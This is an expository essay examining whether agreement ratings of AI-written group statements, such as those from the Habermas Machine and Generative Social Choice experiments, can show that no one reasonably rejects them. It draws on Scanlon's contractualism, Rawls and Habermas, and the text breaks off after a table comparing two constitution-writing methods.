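# Do agreement ratings show that no one rejects an AI-written statement?

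## AI-written group statements and the ratings they receive

An AI-written group statement is a short text that a language model writes based on the written opinions of several people. It is meant to be something they can all agree with. The same people then rate it, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the organizers report the share who agreed.

Attempts to find out what a population thinks are much older than language models. Pollsters have put fixed questions to random samples since the 1930s. Citizens' assemblies bring together residents chosen by lot to discuss a contested policy. Pol.is, a website launched in 2014, lets users post short opinions and vote on one another's. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace this history and say that language models are new in how they handle free text, because people can answer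 in their own words and the output is a new text rather than one participant's popular comment. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, which they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

If 80 or 90 percent of a group agree with an AI-written statement, it doesn't follow that nobody in the group rejects it, or that nobody reasonably could. The second conclusion applies a demanding test from T. M. Scanlon's contractualist moral philosophy, in which a principle is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it.

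### How a group gets its statement

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An example question is whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16.

1. Each member of a small group, typically five people, privately writes a paragraph giving a view and a reason for it. In the 2024 experiments people had five minutes for this and wrote 65 words on average.
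2. A language model drafts a batch of candidate statements from these paragraphs, 32 of them for instance, which differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions.
3. A reward model (a model whose makers have trained it on human ratings or rankings to predict how people would judge a new text) estimates how much each person would agree with each draft. Software turns the estimates into one predicted ranking per person and runs a ranked-choice election on them.
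4. The participants see the top few drafts, rate each one, and rank them. A second election, on these real rankings, picks the winner.
5. The participants write criticisms of the winner, the language model redrafts, and they rate and rank again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Each round has two elections, and people vote in only one of them. Before anyone rates a draft, the software discards most of the drafts that the reward model predicted people would like less.

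Other teams use different procedures, which affects what an approval figure means. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that produces a set of statements to cover different parts of a group. The 100 people whose answers were used to produce the statements never saw them, so the researchers used predicted ratings, and any approval figure from that design is a forecast. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which every participant votes on every final statement, on a five-point scale, and no model fills in missing answers. The stated reason is that AI and human experts have both handled the text by then and may have introduced errors, which would undermine any claim that the result is common ground.

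With either kind of vote, an election among drafts always has a winner. Rankings are relative, so a draft can come first on all five people's lists even if all five dislike every draft they saw. Palomo Hernández similarly argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design does not let a group conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. This seems slightly too strong, since people can give the winner a low rating and criticise it in writing. But in the 2024 experiments they wrote their criticisms of the first winner, and the process stopped after one revision, so there are ratings and rankings of the final text but no written objections to its wording.

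### From a scale to a percentage

A Likert item is a statement that a person rates on an ordered scale of agreement. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues asked people about each group statement, "do you personally agree with this statement?" The seven possible answers, which can be numbered from 1 to 7, were strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, neutral, somewhat agree, agree, and strongly agree.

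The approval rate is the share of people whose rating is on the agreeing side (here, 5 or above, unless the researchers name another cut-off). If five people rate the voting-age statement 6, 6, 5, 5 and 2, the mean is 4.8, approval is 80 percent, and one person disagrees. A second group with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 has the same mean and approval rate.

| | Group A: 6, 6, 5, 5, 2 | Group B: 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
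| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Approval (5 or above) | 80% | 80% |
| Approval (6 or above) | 40% | 0% |
| People who disagree | 1 | 0 |

The two groups have the same mean rating and the same approval rate, but one person in group A disagrees outright and nobody in group B does. You need the lowest ratings to tell whether anyone rejects the statement, and neither summary shows them. Moving the approval cut-off by one step also makes group A, despite its dissenter, look far more enthusiastic than group B.

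Even the full list of ratings does not show how strongly each person objects, or to what. The person who answered 2 may find the statement intolerable, or may prefer a voting age of 18 but be willing to accept 16. A person who answered 5 may agree with the statement overall but object strongly to one sentence.

The published numbers can also be confusing because researchers often have participants rate both the AI-written statement and a plain position such as "Taxes are too high", which participants rate before and after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues compute a "group agreement" index from the ratings of the position. The index is the share of people on one side minus the share on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. A rise in the index means that opinions within the group moved closer together, not that more people approved of the AI-written statement.

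### What the builders claim, and the stronger reading

The people who build these systems mostly make modest claims. Tessler and colleagues gave the aim of the Habermas Machine as "maximizing group approval ratings", and they speak of endorsement and common ground. They also point out that someone may endorse a group statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully sharing the view in it, and that a plurality of views may persist afterwards. In the 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues add a warning about scale: with very large groups, optimising for endorsement might yield short, bland statements that say little of substance. (A text like that could escape rejection entirely, because it would contain almost nothing to reject.)

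The stronger reading comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. Some writers in this field want AI systems to follow principles that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Nobody can assemble everyone affected, so these writers look for substitutes.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, rank such substitutes by cost and accuracy. Real negotiation among all parties is the ideal. Citizens' assemblies count as real bargaining too, perhaps with an AI system taking part in the conversation. Simulated bargaining between models of the parties is cheaper, and applying a rule left over from earlier bargains is cheaper still. Their formal version of the ideal does not count heads. It multiplies together each person's gain from an arrangement x, compared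 with no cooperation:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

If one person out of five gains nothing, the product of the five gains is zero however much the other four gain, but the approval rate could still be 80 percent. Levine and colleagues mention Scanlon's test only in a footnote, as a possible alternative to mutual benefit.

Two other works come closer to Scanlon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a contractualist approach in which the standards for an AI system must be justifiable to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject, and it lists AI-written consensus statements as one way to reconcile differences through agreement. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that where people cannot actually negotiate, software agents should simulate what all affected parties could accept, and it presents this as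 closely mirroring the test of reasonable rejection. However, those agents compare reasons from each person's standpoint rather than tallying ratings.

None of these works concludes from a percentage of "agree" answers that no one could reasonably reject the text. That inference appears when someone treats predicted or reported approval as a measure of agreement, and then treats approximate agreement as a stand-in for the hypothetical agreement of everyone. Each step looks sensible alone, and some proposals already come close to combining them. Revel and Pénigaud report proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the outcomes, which the proposers consider legitimate. They themselves think such outputs should work like a compass, giving a group a sense of possible directions, and that the danger is mistaking them for the collective judgement itself.

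*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that critics repeatedly call endorsement alone an insufficient measure and say participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) describes a "justificatory gap" between the weight people give to such systems' outputs and what the evidence supports, and includes the Habermas Machine in this criticism. Flechtner's data come from 1,980 discussions among language models, with no human raters, so they bear on whether models can reason on a group's behalf but do not settle what a human rating means.

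### The steps between a rating and non-rejection

The psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning someone draws from a score, and of the actions based on that meaning, rather than of the test itself. He applied this to questionnaires and ratings as well as to exams. A seven-point agreement scale is therefore neither valid nor invalid in general. It may be good for finding out which of two drafts people like better but poor for finding out whether anyone would refuse to live under either.

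Messick also named the two ways such an interpretation goes wrong, and both apply here. A measure can be too narrow and leave out part of what it is supposed to capture, as an agreement rating does when it gives people no way to answer "I disagree, but I can accept it". It can also be influenced by something extraneous, such as the habit of saying yes to whatever statement is on the page, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

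In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane recommends writing out every inference between the response and the conclusion, with its assumptions, and then judging whether each is plausible. For a group statement there are four such inferences, and strong evidence for one does not support the others.

Someone who ticks "somewhat agree" on a statement about the voting age may have had no view on it until a few minutes earlier, or may mean only that the text fairly summarizes what the group wrote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that we should ask whether answers reflect real opinions before asking how to combine them. They examined the kind of human feedback data that companies use to train AI systems. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those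 raters were judging something quite different from group statements, so the figure doesn't apply here, but the finding makes it hard to assume that every tick reflects a settled opinion.

A favourable opinion becomes **reflective agreement** if it survives information, counterarguments and time to think. A quarter of an hour per question leaves little time for that. Tessler and colleagues note that even their virtual citizens' assembly, which met in three weekly sessions, lacked the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a period of learning and discussion, are meant to supply what is missing. But as Revel and Pénigaud observe, the result is a hypothetical public will, which is what people would think if they had the chance to learn and deliberate, not what most of them do think.

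Rating a statement in an experiment commits the rater to nothing, so a rating does not show whether the rater would accept a binding decision based on the statement. A person can sincerely agree, on reflection, with a statement in favour of higher taxes and still object to a law that raises their own. Conversely, people who vote against a measure and lose very often accept the result. So neither the dissenter's rating in group A nor the other four ratings show whether the group's statement succeeds.

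**From one sample to everyone affected.** In the usual procedure, each group rates a statement written for that group, so a given statement may have only five raters. If one person in five across the country would object to it, five people drawn at random will include no objector about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The group's ratings are also not a random test of the statement, because the model wrote it to suit that group. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 1.5 percent of a population would object, a random sample of 200 still has about a one in twenty chance of containing no objectors. This hardly matters for an approval rate, but it does matter for a standard that a single well-founded objection can defeat. Some of the people affected may also have had no chance of being selected. For example, the participants in the 2024 experiments were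 adult residents of the United Kingdom, and one of the example questions was whether 16-year-olds should vote.

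## Agreement, acceptance and reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of general principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry). "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs about what a principle would do. "Unforced" excludes agreement that people give because they are in a weak bargaining position. You can "reasonably" reject a principle if your reasons for refusing it are still sufficient after considering other people's reasons for wanting it, given that everyone is looking for principles that the others could not reasonably reject.

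In this theory, a principle is a claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons to act in a certain way. Group statements are often less specific. For example, "We should consider votes at 16 alongside better civic education" is not a principle until someone specifies what it would permit or require, and two people who both agree with it may have different principles in mind.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. So even if everyone affected answered a survey honestly and agreed, the survey would not measure the reasons his test is about.

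### Why the test is about rejection

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, rather than whether everyone could reasonably accept it. He explained why when he first set out the theory in 1982, crediting the point to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a principle imposes severe hardship on some people, when an alternative would impose nothing comparable on anyone. Those people might be self-sacrificing and accept the principle for what they see as the greater good. It would not be unreasonable for them to accept it, but it would not be unreasonable to refuse either. If they could reasonably refuse, the principle is in doubt however willing they are.

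Suppose a hospital ward has five nurses, four of whom have children. An AI system reads their opinions and drafts a statement that nurses without children should work every Christmas. The fifth nurse thinks that children should have their parents at home, so she rates the statement 6 out of 7, and approval is 100 percent. But the nurses could take turns, each working one Christmas in five, and she could reasonably have insisted on that. She understood the statement, nobody pressured her, and she rated it sincerely. A bigger sample or a better-worded question would not have changed her answer.

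Nobody wrongs a willing nurse by letting her volunteer. But under the statement, nurses without children *should* work every Christmas, and that would also bind the next nurse without children, who may be less generous. A high rating from a volunteer doesn't show whether she accepts a principle that assigns people this burden or only one that lets them volunteer for it.

The ward gives an example of each way that agreeing and being able to reject can combine:

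| | Could reasonably reject the rule | Could not reasonably reject the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | The nurse without children accepts working every Christmas | A nurse accepts taking turns |
| Objects | The nurse without children refuses to work every Christmas | A nurse who has always had Christmas off refuses to take turns |

A rating shows, at best, whether someone accepts a principle, whereas Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Approval isn't sufficient to pass that test, because the generous nurse accepts a principle she could reasonably reject. It isn't necessary either, because the nurse who has always had Christmas off can rate turn-taking 1 out of 7 without having a good case against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the related point that inflicting gratuitous suffering is wrong even if no victim happens to object.

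Non-rejection is different again. A nurse who would prefer another rota, but raises no objection to this one when asked, does not reject it. You can find out whether she rejects it by asking her, but to find out whether she could reasonably reject it, someone also has to compare her reasons with everyone else's.

If high approval is not enough, a tempting fix is to require that nobody disagree at all. That would give every objector a veto, including people with bad objections. Scanlon sees this problem in the work of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who holds that a principle is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no principle on the matter. If even one person thinks that some group does not deserve help, a duty to help that group fails. Scanlon asks what has happened to respect for the people whose need that person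 dismisses. In his own theory the objector has to take their need into account, and may then have no sufficient reason to refuse. (Even for Gaus, a "disagree" rating wouldn't settle much, since people can disagree with a rule and still prefer it to having no rule.)

### Comparing objections person by person

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* lists Scanlon's conditions on objections. An objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns a principle's effect on someone and not the general good. It must be individual, meaning that one person raises it on their own behalf. It must also be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position would have it.

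A lot of disagreement in political surveys doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the statement is that the voting age should stay at 18. A retired teacher rates it 2 because she thinks 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote. A 16-year-old who works and pays tax also rates it 2. The teacher is giving her opinion of a policy, and the 16-year-old has a complaint about how the policy treats him, but their ratings are identical.

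Once you have the right kind of objections, you compare them one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, if a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I withdraw my objection. If some alternative would burden everyone less than this principle burdens me, my objection stands, no matter how many people gain a little from the principle.

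In Scanlon's Transmitter Room example, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and relieving it means interrupting a match that many people are watching. Suppose 19 viewers and the technician vote on whether to leave the transmitter on, and everyone votes for what they themselves want. Approval is 95 percent. With a million viewers, it would round to 100 percent, but the technician would be in just as much pain and his complaint would be just as strong.

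I've described the comparison as Scanlon originally understood it, but his view has changed.

 

Until recently Scanlon compared objections only in pairs, setting one person's reason for rejecting a principle against the strongest single reason on the other side. He now calls this a mistake, because of cases like this one. The tide is rising around two rocks, one with a single swimmer and the other with five, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same reason to want rescue, so if you compare them in pairs there is no reason to favour the five, and tossing a coin looks fair. Scanlon now says that the lone swimmer has to consider the reasons of all five. One of those reasons balances her own, and the other four make it unreasonable for her to reject a principle of saving the larger number.

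So numbers do count for Scanlon, but only in one direction. Other people's reasons can add up to make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, but lesser complaints can't combine into a ground for rejecting one, because no single person has the combined complaint. Reasons also add up only when they are relevant to the decision, and he doubts that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is relevant to whether we should relieve someone's great pain. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework*, published the following year, treats the number of reasons as irrelevant, so software that followed it would apply the view that Scanlon has given up.

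Approval percentages don't show whether an objection succeeds. If the six swimmers each voted for their own survival, 83 percent would approve of saving the five, and the sixth swimmer's objection would fail. The technician's objection succeeds in the transmitter case, even though a larger share, 95 percent, approve.

Parfit thought the restriction to individual complaints was wrong. In one of his cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces, a person called Blue and as many as a million others will all die at 30 if we do nothing. We can let Blue live to 70 while the others die at 30, or we can let everyone live to 35. Blue has 35 years at stake and the others have five each, so a person-by-person comparison favours Blue. Parfit calls that conclusion clearly false, and an overwhelming majority would vote against Blue. Scanlon's revision helps somewhat, since it could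 let the others' lost years count against Blue's objection. But that requires a way to weigh many small losses against one large one, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of how to do this. This looks like a real difficulty for him. The case also means that a lopsided vote is sometimes a sign that the lone objection should fail, though you would still need to know what the majority had at stake.

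AI researchers also use the word "contractualist" more loosely. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) apply it to the rule of multiplying people's gains together, which Levine and colleagues later used in their formal ideal. They asked people to pick the best compromise among proposals that would benefit three equal groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for every group, and another would cut it by $1, $101 and $101. Adding the gains favours the unequal proposal (203 to 153), while multiplying them favours the equal one (132,651 to 10,201). When the two rules favoured different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the higher product. This is decent evidence that people don't judge compromises by adding up gains, but the participants were comparing distributions and didn't have to weigh one person's objection against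 another's.

### Agreements that people could keep

Unlike Scanlon, John Rawls asks what everyone would agree to. In his thought experiment, the original position, the parties choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, adds that they may agree only to principles they could honour even if the worst outcome turned out to be theirs. He calls the burdens of honouring such an agreement the strains of commitment. Because of these burdens, agreeing is more demanding than choosing. You can choose a gamble while planning to get out of it if you lose, but to agree in good faith you must intend to accept the result and have reason to believe that you can.

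Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery is necessary for the greatest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks the slaves should reply that the parties to the hypothetical contract would have rejected this principle. One of his grounds is the strains of commitment, since he doubts that anyone could promise in good faith to put up with a lifelong loss of freedom for the sake of other people's greater good. He thinks it would be a mistake for the slaves to object that nobody ever made such an agreement, because the contract is hypothetical anyway.

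Suppose that 90 percent of a county's residents agree with a statement that the county should accept a new prison, before anyone has named a site. Most can expect to live nowhere near it. In Rawls's sense, they have agreed, rather than just made a choice with good odds, only if they could also accept the prison at the end of their own road. A rating scale doesn't prompt anyone to consider that. Whether people answer differently when a decision will bind them is an empirical question.

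Finding a principle hard to live with isn't automatically a good objection to it, though. Rawls notes that people who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may struggle to accept the changes that justice requires, but he says they could not have kept their position anyway.

Jürgen Habermas, after whom Google DeepMind named its system, also makes agreement central. For Habermas (1998), a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it while taking part in a "practical discourse", roughly a shared argument about which norms to live by. Each participant has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Habermas objects that Immanuel Kant assumed one person could test a norm alone, by imagining himself in everyone else's situation. Habermas thinks people whose lives and interests differ a lot have to talk to each other.

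The Habermas Machine meets this condition only in part. People rate, rank and criticise the drafts from their own points of view, which Kant's lone reasoner could not supply. But they write to the software and don't have to answer one another's reasons, and the reward model has already filtered the drafts by predicting how each person would respond. This filtering looks a lot like what Habermas objects to in Kant, except that a model's predictions replace one person's attempt to imagine other people's views.

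Scanlon is not convinced that discussion provides a deeper foundation. He thinks accounts like Habermas's ultimately depend on claims about reasons much like his own. If he is right, there could be a decisive objection that no participant in the discussion thought to raise.

### Ratings as evidence about reasons

Someone who relies on approval rates could accept all of this and still defend them as defeasible evidence (evidence that further facts can overturn) that a principle is justified, even though approval doesn't make it justified. On this view, we should look for a good reason behind any objection, since there may be one, and agreement among a large and well-informed group makes it less likely that any of them has a strong objection we have missed.

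Scanlon's early work gives some support to the idea that acceptance is evidence but can mislead. In 1982 he described moral education as largely a process of learning which justifications other people are in fact willing to accept, and of reassessing their reactions and one's own with more experience. He also said that people who want to be able to justify their actions won't be satisfied with a justification they think is spurious, even if others accept it.

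How much the absence of objections tells you depends on how likely a person with a strong objection is to show it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one of five people has a decisive objection to a statement, that such a person would give a disagreeing rating 80 percent of the time, and that nobody else would disagree. If all five ratings come back without any disagreement, the chance of a hidden decisive objection is

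$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percent. If the person would show the objection only 20 percent of the time, the same clean result leaves the chance at about 26 percent, barely lower than before anyone voted. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

The generous nurse belongs in the second calculation, as does anyone who doesn't realise that the burden will fall on them or doesn't feel entitled to complain. People who weren't asked can't show an objection, so the ratings provide hardly any evidence about them.

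The defence therefore works best when a statement is specific enough that some people would lose by it, and when those likely to lose are among the raters, know what they would lose, and can object without suffering for it. A secret vote on two fully worked-out rotas might come close to meeting these conditions. The defence works badly when a statement is vague, because people can't object to a burden the text never mentions, and when the burdens fall on a few people or on people outside the group.

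The other half of the defence, that an objection points to a reason, seems right to me as far as it goes.

Organizers can at least use a low rating to identify whom to ask, but they can't learn the reason from it, and they may be wrong if they guess the reason from who gains and who loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a lawn that will survive as long as 90 percent of people keep off it, and a rule that lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone outside the minority can object to this rule even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the grass and she gains nothing by objecting. Her complaint, which someone looking only at her material interests would miss, is that the rule treats race as a legitimate ground for handing out benefits.

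There may also be questions on which every option leaves someone with a reasonable objection. Thomas Nagel has argued that this could be true of aid to the very poor, because any principle will either ask too much from the point of view of the affluent or do too little from the point of view of the destitute. In that case no statement could meet Scanlon's standard, and we might have to decide partly by numbers. For cases where someone must bear a severe burden, one proposal in the encyclopedia entry is to minimise the number of people for whom the outcome is unacceptable. An approval rate doesn't measure that number, because some people who disagree could live with the result, and some who agree, like the generous nurse, are accepting a burden they could reasonably refuse.

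## Trials in which people rated AI-written statements

Much of the evidence on how people rate AI-written group statements comes from experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran with the Habermas Machine between January and August 2023. The experiments involved 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online platform that pays people for short tasks, and they knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Their rankings determined which draft the group criticised and which draft won, but the winning statement would not become policy.

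The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are now an outdated measure of how well AI can write for a group. A current model would probably write better statements and get higher ratings. But people would still be answering the same rating question, which is the main reason it is hard to tell from the ratings whether anyone rejects a statement.

### Which text people preferred

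Bakker and colleagues described a forerunner of the Habermas Machine in 2022. People in groups of up to five each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, and the system chose the best of 16 AI-written drafts by predicting how much each member would like them. *Generative Social Choice* reports that participants in that trial scored the AI-written drafts above other members' opinions roughly 78 percent of the time. It adds that Bakker and colleagues discarded a third of their participants for rating inconsistently, so the figure covers only people who rated fairly consistently.

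Tessler and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper that Bakker and colleagues tried several rules for combining the predicted ratings. A utilitarian rule gives everyone's rating the same weight, while a Rawlsian rule counts only the most dissenting member's rating. Suppose the predicted ratings are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one draft and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The utilitarian rule selects the first draft because its ratings total 30 rather than 24, while the Rawlsian rule selects the second because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 2.

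The Rawlsian rule comes fairly close to searching for a text that nobody rejects, although it too always picks a winner. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked-choice election instead. Tessler and colleagues explain that comparing ratings assumes one person's rating of 2 means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. These are good reasons, but an ordinary ranked election gives no special protection to the unhappiest member. Tessler and colleagues say that a different voting rule could amplify minority voices.

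To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. Mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. On each question, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of criticism. They preferred the machine's statement in 56 percent of choices and the mediator's in 44 percent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* presents the 56 percent as the share of participants who preferred AI statements, but it is a share of choices, and each participant made several.

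People could prefer one text 56 percent of the time while disliking both. The participants also answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" for each text. The machine's odds ratio was 1.36, meaning the odds of getting a rating above any given point on the scale were about a third higher for its statements than for the mediators'. If 70 percent of people agreed with the mediators' statements, about 76 percent would agree with the machine's. If only 40 percent agreed with the mediators' statements, about 48 percent would agree with the machine's, and neither would have majority agreement. The odds ratio therefore doesn't show whether most people agreed with the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues report that those statements won broad agreement, so the first case is probably nearer the truth.

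The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. After adjusting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people agreed more with the machine's statements.

They then asked 155 people outside the groups to judge the texts. These judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the amateur mediators' statements, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, or in whether they included the view of the minority, who are the people most likely to reject a group statement. The article's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which presumably refers to the finding about the writer's own opinion.

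In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 people, participants criticised the machine's winning draft and then chose between that draft and the machine's winning revision. They preferred the revision 64 to 68 percent of the time.

People may come to like a text simply because they have worked on it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write criticisms, then rate and rank new statements, some from a version of the machine that had been given the criticisms and some from a version that had not. The participants had done the same work in both cases, and the groups still ranked the statements that drew on the criticisms higher, even after an adjustment for length. This is good evidence that the criticisms improved the text in the groups' eyes. It does not show that the critics found the text acceptable, since someone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree"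 also prefers the revision.

### What happened to opinions on the issue

Participants rated a plain position on each question immediately before and after each session of three discussions. In the three main sets of groups, the agreement index (the gap between the shares on the two sides) rose by roughly 9, 9 and 6 points. The share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set, with similar shifts in the other two.

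The second figure, like the index, concerns the underlying issue, not the AI-written statement. It means that after the discussion, about 61 percent of these groups still had at least one member who was neutral or on the other side. Such a group can still rate its joint statement highly, for example because the statement describes the disagreement well.

As a control, 372 people in 75 other groups rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index barely changed, so reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to bring a group closer to agreement. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in the rounds where human mediators had outperformed the AI, so the method of working from private opinions towards a joint text may matter more than having an AI write it. The control also can't distinguish people persuaded by a good compromise from people who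 moved towards whatever text they were shown.

Participants themselves reported less change, saying their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent. Those who agreed more strongly with the final statement moved further towards the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground lets people shift. It could just as well be that people who are ready to move towards the group tend to like the group's statement.

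They repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, an organization that runs citizens' assemblies, had recruited to match the UK population. This virtual assembly discussed nine questions. Ratings of the group statements were about as high as before, and on five of the questions there was some evidence that opinion had moved in a common direction:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
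| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Tessler and colleagues describe the evidence for the last three shifts as more marginal. There was no change on Brexit. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, though the change in the ratings could be due to chance.

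The asylum question is the most useful one here. After a discussion spent looking for common ground, 49 percent of participants still did not agree that entry should be easier. People in the assembly had generally approved of their group statements, but that approval was not a reliable sign that an asylum policy based on them would meet little resistance.

### Ratings of how well a text fits

*Generative Social Choice* reports a higher figure, which is easier to misunderstand. In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to turn their answers into five statements. They then showed the statements to 100 other US residents, selected to reflect the country by gender and by voting in the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement represented their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings.

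The question was "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" There were seven answers, numbered from 0 to 6: very poorly, poorly, moderately, well, very well, excellently and exceptionally. None of them expresses disagreement. The researchers made the scale lopsided on purpose, so that people could distinguish between statements they broadly agreed with and statements that matched their views in detail. This suits the researchers' aim of describing a range of opinion accurately.

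Neither end of the scale is a good guide to who rejects a statement. Someone may answer "poorly" because she finds the statement abhorrent or because it leaves out the exception she cares about most. She may also find that a statement captures her view poorly and still be willing to live under the law it describes.

The larger problem is how the researchers assigned statements to people. Each person rated all five statements, along with five from a simpler method used for comparison. The researchers then matched 20 people to each of the five statements in the way that made the average rating of the matched statements as high as possible. So the 84 people's ratings are for statements that the researchers picked for them using those same ratings.

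Suppose 100 people belong to five camps of 20, and the system writes one statement for each camp. Everyone rates their own camp's statement 6 and the other four 2. After the matching, all 100 people count as "exceptionally" represented. But the average rating across all five statements is only 2.8, and each statement gets a low rating from 80 of the 100 people.

The average rating was 5.31 for the matched statements. Across all ten statements, the average was 2.74 and the median answer was "moderately". Three of the five were clearly in favour of legal abortion and one was clearly against it. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship. The set is meant to contain statements that many people would reject, because a single text that everyone accepted would probably misrepresent public opinion on abortion.

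The comparison method also shows how much the matching contributes. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers, asked it for five statements, and matched people to them in the same way. With this method, 78 people gave ratings in the top two categories, compared with 84 under the more elaborate procedure. The elaborate procedure seems to help, but the simpler method achieved most of the same agreement.

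The researchers' standard of fairness also has a size threshold. They treat a set of five statements as unfair if at least 20 of the 100 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statement below it. The largest group they found with such a shared preference had five members, far below the threshold. All five gave the top rating to a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases and a lower rating to their assigned statement. The threshold is sensible for dividing five places among a population, but a contractualist would want to hear the five people's complaint, and might also want to hear from the one person who felt less than "well" represented.

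One part of the system, which writes a statement for a cluster of similar people, is instructed to make the lowest level of agreement in the cluster as high as possible and to leave out anything that a member fundamentally disagrees with. To test this, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four from the first survey and checked whether an AI-written statement would have a higher minimum rating than any of the four members' own statements. It did 61 percent of the time, or 79 percent when the system could choose the best of four attempts.

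Those minimum ratings were predictions, however. When the researchers tested the same kind of prediction on statements that people had rated, it was off by 0.93 points on average. An error of that size matters little when estimating the average for a hundred people, but it matters more when predicting whether one particular person would answer 1 or 2. The 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allows for such errors in its mathematical guarantees. It tests the method on existing drug reviews and a Pol.is discussion, so it adds little evidence about how people react to statements written for them.

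### Agreeing with a principle and wanting it to govern

You can agree with a principle without wanting it to apply to everyone. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, asked about the two separately. They compared two ways of having language models write a "constitution", a list of principles that developers train a chatbot to follow. The older method infers principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Their own method also uses the reasons people gave for those choices and descriptions of what people want from AI in general.

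Fifty US adults each saw six principles, three from each list of ten. For each principle they rated two statements, "I personally agree with this principle" and "I believe this principle would be appropriate for governing AI behavior". The scale had five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and people could also answer "unsure". The average ratings were:

| | Older method | New method |
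| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal agreement | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| Suitability for governing AI | 4.44 | 4.39 |

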